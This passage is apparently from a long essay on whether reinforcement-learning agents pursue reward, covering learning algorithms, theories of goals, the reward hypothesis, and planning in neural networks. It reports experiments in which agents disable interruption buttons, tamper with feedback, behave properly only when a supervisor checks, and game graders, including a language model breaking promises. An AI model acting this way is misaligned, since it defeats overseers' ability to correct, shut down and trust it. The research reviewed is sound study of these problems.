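Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next situation. Except when exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Predicted reward therefore guides its choices, as it does a planner's.

But the prediction is only a score for each action. At the start of the toy world, a Q-learner might estimate 10 for Work and 9 for Reach. These numbers rank the actions but contain no information about signatures, buttons or what happens next, so the agent can't use them to work out the value of a sequence it has never tried. If someone changes the reward for pressing the button, the Q-learner's estimates stay the same until it has tried the actions again, whereas a planner recalculates at every step.

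Even then, the agent learns the button's value slowly. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, and the agent takes the button at the start of several episodes. Its estimate for holding the button with eight steps left is 5 after the first of these episodes, 10 after the second, and the correct 40 only after the eighth, because each episode passes information about later rewards back by one step. Stored predictions summarize past experience, but planning requires a way to predict the results of new combinations of actions.

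*Actor-critic* methods combine a policy with a stored prediction. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes the usual arrangement, in which the critic learns to estimate future reward and the actor is a policy that changes by gradient steps. The critic's estimate helps set the multiplier in the update, so the learner can credit an action for doing better than expected. Sutton and colleagues considered something like this essential for rapid learning, since plain REINFORCE is very slow. After training, the actor can run alone, and deleting the critic would not change its actions. A Q-learner, by contrast, cannot choose actions without its estimates.

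| System | Stores or computes a reward prediction? | Uses it to choose actions? | Predicts what actions lead to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning reward maximizer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actor-critic | Yes | No, only to compute updates | No |
| Plain policy gradient | No | No | No |

### Experiments with interruptions

If all these systems ended up maximizing reward, the differences between them would matter less. Experiments show that they often don't.

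*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test worlds on a grid. In one, an agent must walk to a goal through a corridor where it has a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption, which brings the highest expected reward. A2C, an actor-critic learner, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

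Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out why algorithms behave differently when something overrides their actions. They compared Q-learning, two versions of a related method called Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. In a similar off-switch world, Q-learning and one version of Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other version and the evolution strategies disabled it.

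The algorithms differ in whether their value estimates account for interruptions. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, even if a supervisor would prevent it. One version of Sarsa, called Virtual Sarsa, uses the action that the policy would have chosen next. Both therefore learn values for a world without interruptions. Another version, Empirical Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually took next, so its estimates include the reward lost to future interruptions.

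This blindness is useful around an off switch but harmful elsewhere. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two methods that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt also built a test of oversight. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality the same choices earn 2 and 3. But if the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs:

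| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves properly | Exploits | 3 |

A Q-learning agent keeps getting caught because the supervisor replaces its action with Abort. The agent then lowers its reward estimate for Abort, but its estimate for exploiting stays high, so it keeps acting on a reward prediction that is wrong every time.

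The evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well when checked and exploits the flaw otherwise. A planner could reach this policy by predicting what the supervisor would do. Evolution strategies have no world model and make no predictions, but they selected policies of this kind because those scored highest. Behaviour that looks like deliberate deception is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Langlois and Everitt concluded that many reinforcement learning algorithms systematically deviate from reward maximization when something can modify their actions. They didn't test a policy-gradient method, but A2C's behaviour in the earlier experiment suggests that such methods can learn to avoid interruptions too.

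### Experiments with corruptible feedback

Tampering with feedback is closer to the button in the toy world. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied it in a three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so an agent can change the record by pushing them. A standard learner with no world model tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose feedback was secure. Tampering was much easier to find by chance here than two Reaches in a row, because an agent could start by bumping into a block.

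They then replaced reward with approval, a score for how good an action is given its long-term consequences. Each agent learned to take the action with the best immediate score and ignored later scores. This removes the reason to look for blocks, but an agent that passes one can still gain by pushing it.

A further change, called decoupling, deals with that. The learner draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and receives feedback on the other. It then updates only the action that received feedback. Suppose pushing a block adds 100 to whatever score comes back. In an ordinary learner, the extra 100 strengthens pushing, but in a decoupled one it goes to whichever action received feedback, and its effect averages out to zero over many updates for the same reason that a baseline's does. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, an assumption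 the researchers considered too strong for many real settings.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure feedback also registered as tampering in 6 per cent of episodes, so the last figure is about as low as one could expect. Most of the improvement came from changing the feedback, and less from switching from Q-learning to policy gradient. The experiment used only two runs per learner. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, and people might not judge actions as well.

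Uesato and colleagues argued for starting from the algorithm and working out what it favours, whereas much earlier work had assumed that an agent maximizes some utility function and asked what would follow. They reasoned that two algorithms can receive the same feedback and settle on different behaviour. In their tests, leaving one correction out of decoupled Q-learning raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent.

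### Failures that a planner would avoid

A learner can miss good behaviour because it never tries it. Learning by trial is therefore not always the safer option, even though in the toy world the planner takes the button and the learner probably doesn't. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. Training raised the reward that the models could observe but not their score on a hidden measure of safety. The models locked into strategies that already worked fairly well before they had sampled a safer one. Encouraging more exploration didn't solve the problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) identifies a related weakness of basic policy gradient, which it calls diversity collapse, and finds that Q-learning reduces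 it.

A learner can lose reward by tampering when a planner would not. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave PPO agents the task of picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The agents also had three simulated needs that grew over time, and they got reward for relieving these needs by exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. The total reward from needs could not exceed 0.75 per episode. Some agents had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero.

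The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the extra action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. On a second task the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Yet finishing the task would have earned more reward. Metoyer searched for good routes through 200 layouts of the first task and found that pressing reset once or twice and then going to the goal gave a return of at least 1.46, while the trained agents got about 0.7.

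These agents' policies stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than a random policy would, so it is too simple to say that they learned to wirehead. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task. A likely reason is that once a reset has relieved the needs, picking up the key or opening the door brings almost no reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no reward for needs still learned the task in 11 of 20 runs.

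The agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty for each reset was 0.01, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Metoyer also calculated the optimal policy for a simplified version of the task. That policy reached the goal at every penalty, including zero, and stopped using the reset once the penalty passed about 0.01.

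## What it means to say that a system has a goal

After training, a policy-gradient learner in the toy world will probably work on all ten steps, and so will a fixed-utility planner whose utility function counts steps of work. Whether the two share a goal, and whether the learner has a goal at all, depends on what having a goal means. Psychologists and philosophers have defined it in three main ways. Some define a system's goal as an outcome that it represents internally and wants. Others define it as the result in the system's past that explains why it behaves as it does. A third group asks only which goal an observer should assume in order to predict the system's behaviour.

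### Wanting an outcome and expecting to get it

On the representational account, an outcome is a system's goal if the system represents the outcome, wants it, and acts because it expects the action to bring it about. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed this account for animals with Bernard Balleine, Cecilia Heyes and others. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that an animal's action should be explained this way only if experiments show that it results from a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome.

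When a hungry rat presses a lever for food, its goal may be to get the food. But each pellet may instead have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and pressing, in which case the rat could press without representing food at all. Both explanations predict pressing as long as the food stays appealing. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them by making the food unappealing after the rats had learned to press.

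Their rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received a second type whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group of rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method as pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

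The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they used to work for pressed less than the control group. Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group can't explain the difference.

No food came during the final test, because if pellets had arrived, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted something disgusting, and learned to press less. Without pellets, the rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. A link between the lever and pressing contains no information about food, so spoiling the food would not have weakened that link.

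Adams later found that rats press less for spoiled food after moderate training, but press as much as ever after much longer training. By then pressing has become a habit, though it looks the same as pressing to get food until the food is spoiled. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates an agent in the same procedure. The agent earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food magazine, until the food is paired with poison and becomes worth −1.

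In reinforcement learning terms, the moderately trained rat resembles a planner, and the overtrained rat resembles a Q-learner, whose estimates change only with new experience.

The experiment is harder to interpret than it sounds. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that people may seem to act from habit only because the experimenter has not made the outcome unattractive enough.

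Even a rat's desires can lag behind what has happened to it. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to get sugar solution by performing two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Some rats had the injection immediately afterwards, and others had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. When tested the next day, the rats injected immediately did the second action less than the others but the first just as much. In another experiment, some rats tasted the sugar again between the injection and the test, and they did less of the first action too. It seems that a rat may have to discover that it now dislikes the sugar before it cuts back on the early steps towards getting it.

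Balleine and colleagues attribute the quicker drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which things close to the food directly become less attractive. A rat can therefore fail the test even though it was acting to get food, or pass without working out what its action would achieve.

Changing the value of the food tests the rat's desire, but experimenters can also test the belief. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The pecking died away, so the food returned, which started the pecking again. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and such cycles can continue indefinitely. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it should have learned to stop when it got food by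 not pecking.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs or desires, because changing some other assumption can always save the claim. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and gave an example. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how they work for sugar solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty, so an experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that they had no desire for it. But they replied that people see intentions so easily, even in sunflowers turning to the light, that a useful account has to specify when intentions are absent. That reply seems fair, but the objection still means that a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, and that a researcher should vary the test before deciding that an animal or machine has no goal.

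### Telling a machine that the reward has moved

Allen and Bekoff also wanted psychologists to take more account of evolution. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution can fit an animal's reactions to its normal surroundings so well that they look reasoned, and that only unusual situations reveal whether the animal reasons. Training can have the same effect on a machine, so a machine needs a similar test. An experimenter first rewards the system for one action until it performs that action reliably. The experimenter then tells it that reward now comes from a different action and, without further training, checks whether it switches.

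This experiment changes how to get the outcome, whereas the rat experiment made the outcome itself worse. A planning reward maximizer by definition always prefers more reward, so an experimenter can't make it dislike reward the way one can make a rat dislike sugar.

Suppose the toy world has a third action, Rest. Someone tells the agents that from now on Rest earns 1 and Work earns nothing, and that the button is disconnected. A planning reward maximizer that believes this predicts a total reward of 10 for resting and 0 for working, so it rests. A fixed-utility planner that counts steps of work understands the news equally well but keeps working. The policy-gradient learner also keeps working, but it does so because nothing connects the news to its policy.

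A second test can distinguish a fixed-utility planner from such a learner. If a planner that assigns utility to finished boxes receives information that Rest now produces the boxes, it will rest. The learner will keep working regardless of any information it receives about boxes or reward.

A machine's failure on this test is informative only if the machine can take in the new information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Its experiments therefore begin with standard tests of what the agent can do in a grid world, then alter the grid without changing the task's difficulty.

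Language models can be told that a reward has changed, but their responses are hard to interpret. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event. The model could have produced that score by extrapolating from the many descriptions of trauma responses in its training text. Human writing also describes people changing what they do when rewards change, so a model that switches actions when told about a reward may be continuing that pattern. The switch would then be poor evidence that reward guides the model in other situations.

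Being told something can also have different effects from experiencing it. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which some people received a shock after seeing a face and others were only told that the face predicted one. Both groups showed fear when they could see the face, but only those who had received shocks responded when it appeared too briefly to notice. An instruction might similarly fail to change habits that further experience would.

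Researchers can copy a machine exactly, which gives it a great advantage over a rat as an experimental subject. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used copies to run a test very close to the one proposed here. They wanted to know whether language models act on what they believe about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt might not work, since a model might disbelieve the statement, or recognize a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. So they trained two copies of the same model to predict invented documents, which changed the copies' beliefs without rewarding any action. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty, while the other set swaps these preferences.

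Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. In a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run without safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, while the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 9 per cent of the time. For a version from earlier in the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour had come to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 tests, so the trend wasn't limited to honesty.

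On the representational account, this is good evidence that the later version had the grader's approval as a goal in that task. It doesn't settle whether approval was an end in itself or a means to something else, but Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They also point out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward, which is why they needed the experiment.

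### What a behaviour is there for

An overtrained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants. On the representational account this pressing has no goal, yet in an obvious sense the rat presses because pressing used to bring food. On the historical account, this dependence on past results is the basic sense of having a goal.

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the standard formula in the 1970s. A system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a noise, so their function is to pump blood. For a learned action, the "because" refers to the effects of earlier actions of the same kind.

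In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause of behaviour. A triggering cause makes a behaviour happen now, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is a finger pressing the button, and the structuring cause is the electrician who wired the button to the bell. Dretske thought that learning does this kind of wiring in animals, but he also required the animal to have internal states that carry information about its surroundings.

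In a policy-gradient learner, reward during training establishes the links between what the learner observes and what it does. The sight of the workbench triggers Work because training multiplied each change in the parameters by the return that followed. On the historical account, the learner therefore works for reward, even if it cannot represent reward and will never receive any again.

The difficulty is that a past action usually had several results. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training. In training, the program reached the right-hand end, the coin and the reward together, so it isn't obvious which of them it was running for.

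One way to explain the behaviour is to ask which change to the past would have prevented it. The program would still have learned to run to the right-hand end if the designers had put the reward there without a coin, but not if they had kept the coin and removed the reward. So reward explains what training did. But the designers attached the reward to the coin because they wanted a program that collected coins, so an explanation that starts with them would mention the coin too. Anyone who uses the historical account therefore has to say whether they mean the history of the training or of the design.

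A more serious objection concerns two identical machines. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained learner. The copy would behave as the original does in every situation, but on the historical account it would have no goal, because it has no history of reward. Defenders of the account can accept this, as one accepts that a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. The account is meant to explain why a behaviour exists, and it does. But knowing a machine's historical goal may be of little help in predicting what it will do next, which is what people most want to know about a dangerous machine.

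### The goal that best predicts behaviour

Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without knowing its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what it ought to do. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On his interpretive account, a system has goals if this stance lets us predict its behaviour reliably and in detail, and having goals requires nothing more. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) identifies Dennett and Donald Griffin, who studied animal behaviour, as the two influential advocates of wider use of intentional language for animals.

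This can seem to make goals too easy to attribute. A stone could have the goal of lying still, and Tyler, in the Friendly AI dispute, argued that either kind of maximizer can produce any behaviour, so almost anything fits some goal. Dennett discussed a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is, and answered that attributing this desire to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. By contrast, assuming that a chess program wants to win helps people predict moves they could never calculate from its code in time.

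Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. In the toy world, an agent would work for ten steps if it wanted reward and believed that the button was broken, but also if it wanted to work and knew that the button was fine.

Dennett would look for other situations where the predictions differ. For example, one could convince the agent that the button works and see whether it reaches for the button. If two interpretations fit equally well in every possible situation, he would say there is no fact about which is correct. Someone who holds the representational account would look inside the agent instead.

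Researchers can inspect a neural network's internal activity, but that alone doesn't establish whether it has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also uses probes, which try to read goal-relevant information from an agent's internal activity before and after it reasons. But a probe can find information that the agent never uses. For example, a fixed-utility planner may predict reward perfectly but ignore it when choosing actions, so a probe for reward would succeed even though reward isn't the planner's goal. The evidence is stronger if changing the information inside the agent also changes what it does.

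### The accounts applied to three agents

The table gives each agent's goal under each account. The learner in the table has a simple policy that does no planning, like the learner in the toy world.

| Agent | Representational | Historical | Interpretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning reward maximizer | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Fixed-utility planner | What its utility function counts | What its utility function counts | What its utility function counts |
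| Policy-gradient learner | None | Reward | Working, if anything |

Wright's formula has to be read somewhat loosely to cover planning reward maximizers. When one reaches for the button for the first time, no earlier reach can explain the action. But its search chose this plan because of the reward it would bring, and that satisfies the "because" in the formula. If the button is broken, one has to add that the search generally chooses plans that do bring reward.

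Under the historical account, the fixed-utility planner's goal also depends on how far back one looks. The planner that fakes its camera feed does so because its utility function counts boxes on camera. It chose that plan to get pictures of boxes, which are also its goal under the other two accounts. But its designers gave it that function because they wanted real boxes, so looking further back makes real boxes the goal.

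The accounts differ mainly over the learner. It doesn't predict that working will bring anything about, so on the representational account it has no goal. A more complicated network might come to represent finished boxes and act to get them. Its goal would then be boxes, even though it was trained with reward.

On the interpretive account, what goal, if any, the learner has depends on the period one is trying to predict. During training, one can roughly predict how its behaviour will change over thousands of episodes by assuming that it seeks reward, but one would also expect it to take the button, which it probably won't. Once the designers freeze its parameters, assuming that it wants to work gives better predictions, but hardly better than simply saying that it works whenever it can. Dennett might then see no reason to say that it has a goal.

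Reinforcement learning researchers often use the word "goal" without choosing between these meanings. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is true of the toy-world learner during training if "trying" has its historical meaning, but false if trying requires the learner to represent reward.

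### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a number that the agent receives as reward. Michael Littman, another computer scientist, later took up this idea, which is known as the reward hypothesis. It would seem to support Welch's view that Dewey's alternatives to reward maximizers would be reward maximizers too.

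Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories of observations and actions, and among gambles over such histories. They then ask when there is a reward for each step that ranks everything in the same order. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, the utility must have the form

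u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can vary by step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms in their theory of rational choice. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, one either prefers one of them or is indifferent. *Transitivity* means that preferences never form a cycle. *Independence* means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse their order. *Continuity* means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

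The fifth axiom is new, and concerns time. Putting the same first step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the difference in their value by γ(t):

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Some ordinary goals break this rule. Suppose a hospital manager wants a robot to make two trips, one in each of the hospital's two lifts. Let the reward be e for a ride in the east lift and w for a ride in the west lift, without discounting. One ride in each earns e + w. This must be more than the 2e earned by two east rides, so w must be greater than e. It must also be more than the 2w earned by two west rides, so e must be greater than w. No two numbers meet both conditions. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with the same structure, and note that a reward can express it if the reward depends on a suitable record of what happened earlier.

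Goals with a constraint can break the independence axiom instead. Suppose the manager wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the average safety score is at least zero. Plan A averages half a delivery with a safety score of 0, and plan B makes one delivery with a score of −1. The manager prefers A because B is not allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows its plan or stays put. Staying put makes no deliveries but has a safety score of +1. With the coin toss, A averages a quarter of a delivery and a score of 0.5, while B averages half a delivery and a score of 0. Both are now allowed, so the manager prefers B. No reward of the required kind can reproduce this reversal. The numbers come from an example by Bowling and colleagues.

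One could respond that such preferences are irrational, or that the reward hypothesis is too narrow. Abel and colleagues lean towards the second view. They point out that completeness rules out values that can't be compared. Some philosophers think happiness and justice can't be compared, and neither can a walk on the beach and breakfast. Independence also rules out some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues don't reject the hypothesis, but they want researchers to notice what is lost when a goal is written as a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals. David Abel also co-authored the 2023 proof, and neither side disputes the mathematics.

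When preferences satisfy all five axioms, the theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists. It doesn't require the agent to receive that reward from outside, predict it, or store it anywhere, so an agent can have a goal in this sense without being a planning reward maximizer. The preferences may not even belong to the agent, since Bowling and colleagues extend the result to the goals of a designer who sends rewards to a separate learner. Their framework treats two policies that produce the same histories as equally good, so it cannot distinguish a planner that works for the sake of reward from a learner that works out of habit.

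Even a stone can be described as a reward maximizer, given a reward for lying still. Similarly, any policy that always chooses the same action in a given situation earns the highest possible total under a reward of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for every other action. For the learner that always works in the toy world, this invented reward counts steps of Work, and the learner earns the maximum of 10. It also earns 10 under the reward that actually trained it, but it could have earned 40 by taking the button. The learner does not represent either reward.

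## When reward-shaped learners begin to plan

The toy-world learner's policy was too simple for planning. But the policy-gradient rule, which makes actions more probable when a high return follows them, works just as well on a large neural network, and it doesn't restrict how the network chooses actions. If looking ahead earns more reward than reacting, training can strengthen whatever computation in the network looks ahead. Hibbard expected something like this when he held that reasoning evolved to serve learning.

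The training method therefore doesn't settle whether the trained system plans. If it does plan, what it plans for is a separate question. A network that searches for ways to finish boxes may behave exactly like one that searches for ways to get reward, as long as finished boxes bring the reward.

### A network that learned how two rooms work

An early example came from Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind in 2018. They used the two-step task, which psychologists had designed to distinguish habit from planning in people. The player chooses A or B. Suppose A leads to the first of two rooms 80% of the time and to the second room otherwise, while B does the opposite. One room gives a reward more often than the other, and occasionally the two rooms' reward rates swap without warning.

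Now suppose a player chooses A, lands in the second room by chance, and gets a reward. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions would choose A again. Someone who understands how the choices lead to the rooms would choose B, because B usually leads to the second room, which now looks better.

Wang and colleagues used a model-free, actor-critic method to train a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next. After they froze its parameters, the network behaved like the person who understands the rooms. It could still respond to reward because its inputs included its last action and last reward, which the simple learner in the toy world never received. In effect, slow learning through the parameters had produced a second, faster kind of learning in the network's activity.

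This shows that the network's choices depended on how the rooms were connected, but it is weaker evidence of planning. A network could pass the test without looking ahead by following the rule "after a reward that followed an unusual move, switch". Ruling out that explanation requires finding a plan inside the network and showing that the network uses it.

### Finding the plans in a Sokoban network

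Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a model-free network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play it. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and it processes each observation several times before it moves. It rivalled systems with built-in planning and solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute. The network may have been planning, but a large collection of learned tricks might have produced the same results.

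Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a network of this kind, which they had trained on 250 million steps of play. They needed a definition of planning that didn't presuppose an explicit world model, so they said an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the result when it acts.

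Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network would plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read the answers from the network's activity. The network keeps 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe with five possible answers has only 160 weights. That is far too few to solve Sokoban, so a probe that predicts the agent's later moves must be getting most of its information from the network. As a check, they trained similar probes on the board itself, and these did much worse.

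Across a whole board, the answers formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In some puzzles the network began with a direct route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target.

They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of processing per episode. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those rounds, so the plan was getting better before the agent moved.

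A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the most important experiment altered the plans. Researchers can take the weights a probe uses to recognize an answer and add them to the network's activity, which pushes the network towards representing that answer. Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only when the agent solved the puzzle the long way, and they compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

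| Route they altered | Layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 95% | 34% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90% | 30% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 99% | 28% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56% | 32% |
| Box's route | 2 | 73% | 31% |
| Box's route | 3 | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the network's activity on the short route. But this disturbance can't account for most of the difference, especially in the third layer, and the routes the probes read out changed along with the behaviour.

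Planning and its benefits also seem to have developed together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from time to think.

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is more qualitative, resting largely on examples of the network dropping or improving routes. The network's memory is shaped like the board, which may have made planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

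The network's plans end with boxes on targets. Putting boxes there also brings reward in Sokoban, so the experiments couldn't separate planning to place boxes from planning to get reward. They give no reason to think that the network also represents reward, and the goal of putting boxes on targets is enough to explain its plans.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people were wrong to expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably makes choices like getting the reward for eating pizza without the pizza, over eating the pizza without the reward. The argument runs roughly as follows:

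1. In policy-gradient training, reward determines how the parameters change. It isn't something that the policy has to perceive or think about.
2. Each change strengthens whatever processing produced the rewarded actions. If thoughts about pizza led to eating pizza, those thoughts gain influence.
3. Training can strengthen the pursuit of reward only if the network already sometimes acts for the sake of reward.
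4. A network that already wants pizza and understands its own training has reason to avoid reward without pizza, because that reward would change what it wants.

Turner concluded that a trained agent might seek reward, but won't by default. The fourth premise is the same reasoning that made the car-painting AI resist a new goal, but here it gives a capable agent a reason not to wirehead.

Some of the disagreement that followed was about words. Critics pointed out that "the optimization target" is ambiguous because a training algorithm and the policy it trains can have different targets. Reward can be the target of training, for example, without being the target of the network. *Two Notions of a Goal: Target States vs. Success Metrics* draws a similar line between what a system pursues and the measure of success that guides its learning. After training ends, the system still pursues things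 but no longer learns. People never stop learning, so they do both at once.

Other critics objected that the argument fails for agents that plan with a reward function, such as AIXI. Turner accepted a limit of this kind in a September 2023 note, where he wrote that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO.

Language models cheat on tests to get reward, which is the basis for a stronger-sounding objection, but cheating doesn't show that reward is what they want. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. In a famous example of hacking, a program in a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles, though it had no concept of a reward process to seek. Conversely, a model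 would be seeking reward without hacking if it considered faking a test result, suspected that the grader would notice, and did the job properly instead.

The third premise seems to me the weakest point when the argument is applied to language models, because they don't start from nothing.

Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have trained on plenty of text about tests and graders, so some of their early attempts may include reasoning about what a grader would want. If those attempts score better than the others, each update makes similar attempts more likely.

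Soubki and colleagues showed that training can't make a trait more common if none of the policy's possible outputs has it. Turner's third premise is therefore correct about when reward-seeking can start, but a language model may already be able to produce reward-seeking outputs on the first day of training.

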